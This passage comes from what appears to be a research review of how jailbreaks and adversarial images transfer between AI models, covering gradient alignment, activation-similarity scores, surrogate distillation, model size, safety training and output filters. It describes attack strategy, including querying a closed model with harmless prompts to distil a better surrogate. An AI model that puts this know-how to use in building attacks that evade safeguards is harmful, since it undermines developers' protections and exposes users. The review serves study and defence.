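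Training experiments show that deliberately changing gradient alignment changes transfer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *TRS* describes a way to train several networks together while penalizing both similar gradients and sharp curvature. The resulting ensembles resisted eight white-box attacks better than six earlier kinds of ensemble did, and both penalties contributed. In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020), training a model so that its gradients were nearly orthogonal to a reference model's made it considerably more robust to transferred attacks. But a defender can change alignment only with models they have, and a low cosine similarity between a closed model's gradients and a reference model's doesn't show that the closed model is safe from attacks crafted on the reference model.

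### Gradient similarity between image-text models

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured gradient alignment for open models that match images with captions. The surrogate was a CLIP model with a transformer encoder. The targets were a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder and two models with different designs, ALBEF and TCL.

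They optimized perturbations on a real photograph, on random noise, and on the average of all images in the dataset, then added each perturbation to the real photograph. All three worked on the surrogate. The perturbations optimized on noise or on the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, and their gradients were also less aligned with those models' gradients. Both transfer and alignment held up better on the other CLIP model.

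Yu and colleagues conclude that part of every attack depends on features specific to the surrogate rather than on the image's content, and they designed an attack that subtracts an estimate of that part. The measurement agrees with the classical theory, though it covers only three targets and one surrogate. It also uses a loss for matching images to captions, and gradients that align well for that loss may not align well for a jailbreak loss.

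### A similarity measure based on nearest neighbours

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compare language models using activations rather than gradients. They give two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and record each model's activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. Within each model, they link each prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

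Here is the same calculation with four prompts and only one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: bake bread | B | B |
| B: bake a cake | A | A |
| C: repair a bicycle | D | D |
| D: repair a car | C | A |

The models share three links (A to B, B to A and C to D) out of five different links in total, so the score is 0.6. With 100 neighbours per prompt, a score of 0.5 means that the models agree on about 67 of them. Choosing neighbours at random would give a score of about 0.005.

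The models can have different tokenizers and different numbers of activations, because the similarity score depends only on which prompts are close together within each model. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the score. In the two-network proof by Gupta and colleagues, a random rotation makes an attack on the activations fail, but the networks would still score a perfect 1. Ignoring rotations is appropriate for text jailbreaks but misleading for attacks made directly on activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of Gupta and colleagues' work, classes image jailbreaks as attacks on activations.

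### Results on 20 open language models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 published jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A single sample would have been unreliable, because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1 across the ten replies.

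In the study, a prompt's strength is its average score on the source model, and a prompt succeeds on the target if the best of ten replies scores at least 0.5. AUROC measures how well strength on the source separates the prompts that succeed on the target from those that fail. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

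No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Among pairs with low similarity, AUROC varied and was sometimes high. High similarity therefore seemed sufficient for this kind of transfer, but it was not necessary. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose more steadily with similarity.

### How much the correlation supports

Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs of models, but only 190 are distinct, because the similarity score and the AUROC, which they average over the two directions, are the same for A and B as for B and A. These 190 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in 19 of them. Only six models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relationship among large models is based on 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

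Averaging over the two directions of transfer also hides differences between them that would matter to an attacker. For example, strings transfer better in one direction than in the other between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which no symmetric score can show.

The researchers chose the layer 80% of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. Testing that choice on the same models makes the result look better than it would on new ones. A stricter test would fix the layer first and then try it on a fourth model family.

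AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model ranks it by success on the target, not how many prompts will work. Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 on the source. One target complies with the first three, and another complies only with the first. The AUROC is 1 for both targets, but the success rates are 75% and 25%. A company that knows its model has a high AUROC with an open surrogate might therefore still not know whether to expect many successful attacks or hardly any.

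Some of the separation may be unrelated to how similar the two models are. A clumsy jailbreak fails on nearly every model, and a barely harmful request may succeed on nearly every model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that success depended on the model, how vulnerable the request was, and how potent the suffix was. If some attacks are easier or harder across all models, that would explain why some dissimilar pairs still have a high AUROC. Models from one developer also often share training data and safety methods, which could raise both their similarity and their AUROC.

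Most of the 33 methods are also not transfer attacks in the strict sense, because they weren't optimized on the 20 source models. They include role-play, persuasion and encoded text developed elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows which models share weaknesses to well-known jailbreaks, but not directly which surrogate an attacker should use to craft a new string.

### Surrogates distilled from harmless answers

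Training a surrogate on the target's answers is an old idea. Papernot and colleagues used it against commercial classifiers, and Zou and colleagues used it to explain Vicuna's success. Angell and colleagues used distillation to test whether making two models more similar makes attacks transfer better between them.

They trained three surrogates to imitate three targets from other families. They used the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. They never used the target's replies to harmful requests.

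| Target | Surrogate before distillation | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The first row gives the scores before and after, and the other two give the approximate size of the gain. The largest gain corresponds to a rise from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours out of 100. Similarity rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off. In a control experiment within the Llama family, distillation hardly changed similarity.

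These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers measured similarity on 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, the same 52,000-instruction collection they used for the distillation, so the surrogates had already trained on the test prompts.

For each version of the surrogate, Angell and colleagues selected the published jailbreaks that were strong on it and averaged the target's scores on those prompts. This average rose with distillation in all three cases. The prompts and the target hadn't changed, so no prompt had become more effective, but distillation had changed which prompts were selected. For example, if three selected prompts score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the target, the average is 0.5. If the third is no longer selected after distillation, the average rises to 0.75. The distilled surrogate had become a better predictor of which existing jailbreaks would work on the target, perhaps because it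 resembled the target more, or perhaps because its added refusals left only the strongest prompts.

The more relevant experiment optimized new strings on each surrogate before and after distillation. Strings from the distilled surrogates transferred better in all three cases, at every minimum strength the researchers set, and the advantage was greater for larger surrogates. The researchers plot these gains but don't give figures for them.

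This is good evidence that distillation can improve a surrogate, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes the surrogate's wording and its tendency to refuse. The transfer curves did not follow the similarity curves closely, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be to train the same surrogate on a third model's answers and test it against the original target. If transfer improved just as much, resemblance to the target would not explain the improvement. The title of the paper's later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes a stronger causal claim than three distillations can support.

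Distillation may also not help against a target as resistant as Llama-2-7B-Chat, on which strings from its imitator DistilLlama2 had almost no effect.

### Can outputs stand in for hidden activations?

An outsider can't calculate the neighbour score for a closed model, because it requires activations from inside the model. Distillation needs only the model's answers, which an outsider can collect. An attacker could send a closed model 52,000 harmless instructions, and a filter for harmful requests would not flag them. Angell and colleagues designed their experiment with this case in mind but did not try it on a closed model. The attacker could not check whether distillation had increased similarity, and would have to judge the surrogate by how well its attacks transfer.

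Angell and colleagues also cite Model Mimic Attack, a 2024 method that repeatedly trains a surrogate to copy a closed classifier and provably finds a transferable input after finitely many queries. The proof applies to classifiers, and copying a chatbot's open-ended answers is a much larger task.

Choosing among existing surrogates by comparing their answers with the target's would take fewer queries, but agreement on ordinary inputs is probably a poor guide. Liu and colleagues chose 100 photographs that all five of their networks labelled correctly, and the networks' gradients were still nearly orthogonal. Two chatbots can also give the same answers to everyday questions but respond quite differently to a nonsensical string.

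Agreement on mistakes may be more informative. Liu and colleagues tested images crafted on VGG-16. Among the images that fooled both networks in a pair, two ResNets gave the same wrong label 24% to 35% of the time, VGG-16 and a ResNet 18% to 21%, and GoogLeNet and any other network 13% to 15%. The gradient cosines put the pairs in nearly the same order, but measuring agreement requires only the networks' labels. For language models, an attacker could similarly send a sample of known jailbreaks to the closed model and to each candidate surrogate, then choose the surrogate that fails on the same ones. None of these studies tests this method on a closed chatbot. It would also require sending harmful requests to the target, which a transfer attacker may be trying to avoid.

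The developer of a closed model has none of these difficulties and could use the neighbour score to choose surrogates for the pre-release tests that Cox and Bunzel propose. Those tests would also measure attack success rates, which a similarity score does not.

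## Whether simpler targets resist transferred attacks

The classical claim about simple targets concerns the target alone, whereas a similarity score describes a pair of models. A less complex model has a smaller input gradient $S$, so an attack from any surrogate can raise its loss less. Demontis and colleagues illustrated this by training one small neural network on handwritten 8s and 9s with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the average input gradient and the error rate under attack both fell.

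The claim that simpler targets resist transferred attacks holds only among models that use the same learning algorithm, so it doesn't cover two closed models from different companies. It might cover two sizes of one company's model if the company trained both the same way, which makes model families the closest available test.

### What "complexity" could mean for a frontier model

Demontis and colleagues mention both the number of neurons and the strength of regularization as ways to control complexity, though their own comparison of neural networks varied only the regularization. For a commercial chatbot, a "simpler" target could mean several different things:

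- Parameter count is the usual meaning of "size". It belongs to the classical definition, but developers can regularize a large network heavily, so the count alone says little about $S$.
- Smoothness is how gently the output changes as the input changes. The classical theory depends on this property, and outsiders can't measure it in a closed model.
- Adversarial training can make a model smoother around the inputs it covers without removing any parameters.
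- Safety training teaches a model to refuse. In classical terms, it may change where the loss starts more than how fast it rises. A model that refuses by a wide margin needs a bigger push, even if its gradient is as large as before.
- Filters are separate models that screen requests or replies. They add parameters and components to the product, yet they make it harder to attack.

Developers of closed models publish very little about any of these, so a test of size has to start with open models.

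### Image attacks on larger and smaller models

Jia and colleagues included two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL among their targets, and the tenfold difference in size had no clear effect on how often attacks succeeded. Their strongest attack, IAU-FOA, succeeded on 82.1% of image pairs with the 7-billion-parameter version and 82.3% with the 72-billion-parameter version. Across all eight attacks they ran, the gap was never much more than 4 percentage points, and the larger model was more vulnerable to some attacks and the smaller model to others.

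This may be because most of the extra parameters are in the language model, while the perturbation has to fool the vision encoder. The InternVL3 family is a better test because its largest models also have a much larger encoder. Under M-Attack, its 78-billion-parameter version was a harder target than the 14-billion version by about 20 points, the opposite of what the classical claim would suggest if complexity meant size. Under IAU-FOA, the gap between them was no more than 4 points.

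Gradient alignment between surrogate and target could explain the InternVL3 result better than model size. One of the five surrogates was the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3, which probably resembles the 14-billion version more closely than the 78-billion one. M-Attack may have depended on that resemblance more than IAU-FOA did. Nobody has measured the gradients involved, so this is a guess.

### Do the GPT-5.6 tiers show an effect of size?

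OpenAI sells its closed model GPT-5.6 in three tiers, and their order of vulnerability was the same for all three attacks that Jia and colleagues tried in August 2026.

| Attack | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 | 24.5% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| MPCAttack | 25.0% | 29.9% | 31.5% |
| IAU-FOA | 55.7% | 59.6% | 61.4% |

If Luna is the smallest and Sol the largest, smaller targets resisted better, which fits the classical claim. With 1,000 image pairs per target, a gap of up to about 4 points could be chance, so the order of Terra and Sol is uncertain. The gap of 6 to 8 points between Luna and Sol is probably real. The agreement between the three attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same surrogates and pictures.

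It is unclear whether the GPT‑5.6 tiers differ mainly in size. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as fast and cheap. It refers once to "three model sizes" but gives no parameter counts, and elsewhere it calls them "durable capability tiers" that can advance at different speeds. It doesn't specify whether the three share a vision encoder, training data or a training method. One tier could be a smaller network trained from scratch, and another a distilled copy of a larger one.

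Price is a poor substitute for a parameter count. At launch in June, a million input tokens cost $5 on Sol and $1 on Luna, a ratio of 5. Five weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and left Sol's unchanged, which raised the ratio to 25. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency gains in the models, the systems that run them and the software around them. Anyone estimating the models' relative size from price would have gotten very different answers in June and August.

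The scoring alone could also produce a trend like this, because it relies on each target's own descriptions of the altered image and the goal image. If the attack makes both Luna and Sol identify the same harbour as a cake, but Luna describes cakes less consistently, Luna's two descriptions will match less often and it will look more resistant than it is. A simple control would be to have each model describe the same unaltered picture twice and check how often the judge accepts the match. The Qwen result is some evidence against this explanation, since the 72-billion-parameter model presumably describes images better and was no easier to fool.

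Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to fool than the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 to 11 points under each of the five strongest attacks. The two models also have different version numbers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of tier from that of generation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the lower-tier Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were within 2 points of each other under the same attacks.

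Results from the closed models weakly support the idea that higher tiers are easier to fool with altered images, and results from the open models don't confirm that size is the reason.

### Rankings of targets that change with the attack

In the results from Jia and colleagues, whether Claude or Gemini is more vulnerable depends on the attack, so vulnerability does not depend on the target alone.

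| Attack | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 | 66.9% | 55.3% | 63.0% | 52.5% |
| MPCAttack | 68.3% | 71.3% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| IAU-FOA | 75.6% | 81.2% | 74.4% | 77.6% |

Under M-Attack-v2, the attack success rate was almost 12 points higher on Claude Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Switching to MPCAttack added about 1 point on Claude and 16 on Gemini, which made Gemini's rate 3 points higher. That difference alone could be chance, but under IAU-FOA it grew to almost 6 points. The ranking of the older pair of models reversed in the same way. All three attacks used the same surrogates, perturbation budget and image pairs, so the reversal comes from how each attack used its surrogates.

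Some of the ranking was stable. Among the six commercial models in the main test, GPT-5.4 was the hardest to fool and Claude Opus 4.8 the easiest under each of the five strongest attacks that shared these surrogates. In a rough analysis of variance on those 30 success rates, the attack accounted for about 67% of the variation, the target for 27%, and particular combinations of the two for 6%. So the target matters, though these percentages would change with a different selection of attacks or models.

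Even the stable positions in the difficulty ranking may depend on the choice of surrogates. Older Claude models were the hardest commercial targets in Li and colleagues' 2025 study, but that study used only CLIP encoders as surrogates.

#### Why the classical formula allows this

The original derivation assumes that the attacker takes one step along the surrogate's gradient. For an attack that arrives at its perturbation $\delta$ in some other way, the same straight-slope approximation gives

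$$\Delta\ell \approx \|\delta\|_2 \cdot \cos(\delta, \nabla\ell) \cdot S.$$

The cosine is now between the finished perturbation and the target's gradient. It equals $R$ when the perturbation follows the surrogate's gradient exactly. Two attacks can produce different perturbations from the same surrogates, so a target's cosine can differ between attacks while its $S$ stays the same.

Suppose target A has $S = 2$, target B has $S = 1$, and every perturbation has length 1.

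| | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Loss increase on A | Loss increase on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second attack | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Target B is smoother than target A, and the first attack damages it less, but the second attack damages it more. A's gradient is twice as long as B's, so B is the easier target only when the cosine between the attack and its gradient is more than twice A's. A ranking of targets is therefore stable across attacks when their gradient sizes differ a lot and their alignments with the attacks differ little.

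Success rates reflect only the product of the cosine and $S$, so we can't infer from one table of them which closed model is smoother. Since outsiders know neither factor for Claude or Gemini, some combination of values would fit almost any reversal, and the results neither confirm the theory nor count against it.

### Model size and optimized strings

Studies of text attacks can compare more open models, which developers often publish in several sizes trained in similar ways. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated attacks on language models, includes six such model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Under four attack methods, robustness did not correlate with size within families, but it differed greatly between families. The paper takes this as evidence that training data and procedures matter far more than size for robustness.

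The one exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where attacks succeeded more often on the largest models. The paper suggests that smaller models couldn't recall the text. For the other requests, an attack counted as successful if the model only attempted the harmful task, so lack of skill didn't make a model look safe.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of model sizes by turning language models into classifiers, for example to sort spam from ordinary email. This let them define a successful attack clearly, as one that flips a correct label. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They optimized a separate attack string for each input, directly on the target model.

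Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. For film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. For spam, one model was easier to fool than another that had a fiftieth as many parameters. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Howe and colleagues also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 14 billion parameters, and here the larger models resisted better at every step. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the trend doesn't come from small models that never refused. They attribute the trend to the chat models' safety training, which the classifiers lacked. In their other experiments, larger models needed fewer adversarial training examples to reach a given level of robustness. Size may therefore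 help mainly by making the same training more effective.

### Training models of a fixed size

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, varied model size and training separately. They attacked each model with optimized strings, a second language model that rewrote the request after each failure, and stock templates such as role-play. The table gives success rates within ten steps on 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, as judged by another language model.

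| Target | Optimized strings | Rewritten requests | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned on example replies | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, plus preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, plus reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

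Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to resist optimized strings better than smaller ones, but size seems to help little against the other attacks. Most of the apparent benefit comes from the comparison with the smallest model. In tests by Howe and colleagues, that model refused only about 56% of harmful requests even without an attack. Between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, the success rate for optimized strings fell by 8 points.

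The Tulu models all have the same architecture and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on example replies cut the success rate of optimized strings from 100% to 31%, and later training raised it to 54%. For templates, the rate fell to 50% and then rose to 90%. Training explains more than size in these results, and later training stages can't be assumed to make a model safer. Meade and colleagues had found preference-trained models more resistant to optimized strings than fine-tuned ones, but here preference training reduced resistance. The two studies used different models and training data, and the attack ran for only ten steps here, compared with up to 24 hours in the study by Meade and colleagues.

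Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. Optimized strings needed about 20 times as much on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Most of the increase comes from running a bigger model at every step of the attack, since the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. A transfer attacker avoids that extra computation because the optimization runs on the surrogate.

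#### Training that helps against one attack and hurts against another

Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that its developers had trained further for safety using reinforcement learning. This training lowered the success rate of rewritten requests from 98% to 75% but raised that of optimized strings from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the training used natural-language attacks, which optimized strings rarely resemble. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot rank them, and neither can a single scale of safety, because their order depends on the attack.

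*HarmBench* tested a form of adversarial training that keeps a pool of optimized attack strings, updates them against the model as it trains, and teaches the model to refuse them. Direct string attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. Nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 changed the success rate by less than 2 points.

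The same model was also the most resistant to strings transferred from other models. This suggests that its training did more than flatten or scramble its gradients. A defence that did only that could stop direct attacks, which rely on the gradients, but should leave the model vulnerable to transferred strings.

The protection was weaker against attacks that did not resemble the training strings, including rewritten requests. Howe and colleagues found a similar limit when they adversarially trained models on strings placed at the end of the input. Attack success rates fell below 5% for models of every size, but even the largest models lost most of their protection when the string came at the beginning.

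#### Does the same hold for transferred strings?

Nearly all these experiments attack the target directly, so they provide evidence about the target's own weakness, which $S$ is meant to capture. But direct attacks can exaggerate how well a target resists transferred attacks, as they did for the simple linear SVM in the digit experiments.

There is little evidence from transferred strings on whether a target's size affects its resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues report a 15% success rate for strings transferred to Qwen3-8B, but they tested no other size, and they name two different surrogates for the experiment. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both resisted nearly all the transferred strings in the prompt-injection study, so it could not show a difference between them. Size gave the larger Vicuna models little protection against Zou and colleagues' strings from Vicuna-7B.

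### Safeguards as part of the target

A commercial service adds protections that none of the open-model comparisons include. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests and runs classifiers that check replies for cyber and biological misuse as the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI can pause a flagged reply while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and decides whether to withhold the reply. The company also looks for patterns across a user's conversations. The exact safeguards differ between Sol, Terra and Luna.

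For a jailbreak to work on such a product, the model has to comply and the reply has to get past the safeguards. The success rate is the product of the two probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{model complies}) \times \Pr(\text{reply passes} \mid \text{model complies}).$$

Suppose product A's model complies with 40% of attacks and its filter lets through 10% of the resulting replies, so attacks succeed 4% of the time. Product B's model complies with only 10% of attacks, but its filter lets through 80% of the replies, so attacks succeed 8% of the time. Product A is safer even though its model is four times as likely to comply.

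A model with a filter is more complicated than the model alone, and harder to attack. This doesn't refute the classical claim, which is about how strongly one algorithm is regularized during training, but it does mean that "simpler" can't just mean that a product has fewer parts. A filter that blocks a reply outright also fits poorly with the classical formula, because small changes to the input may have no visible effect until one crosses the filter's threshold.

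The safeguards probably matter much less for the image results, because misuse classifiers have no reason to block a false description of a cake.

Filters can be targets too, and many are classifiers of the kind that Howe and colleagues studied. Their results suggest that a developer can't rely on making a filter larger to resist adversarial text, and that adversarial training would help more. A transfer attacker who expects a filter needs an input that works on the chat model and gets both the request and the reply past the filter. A surrogate that resembles the chat model may not help the attacker predict what the filter will block, because the developer may have built the filter from a different model and trained it on different data.
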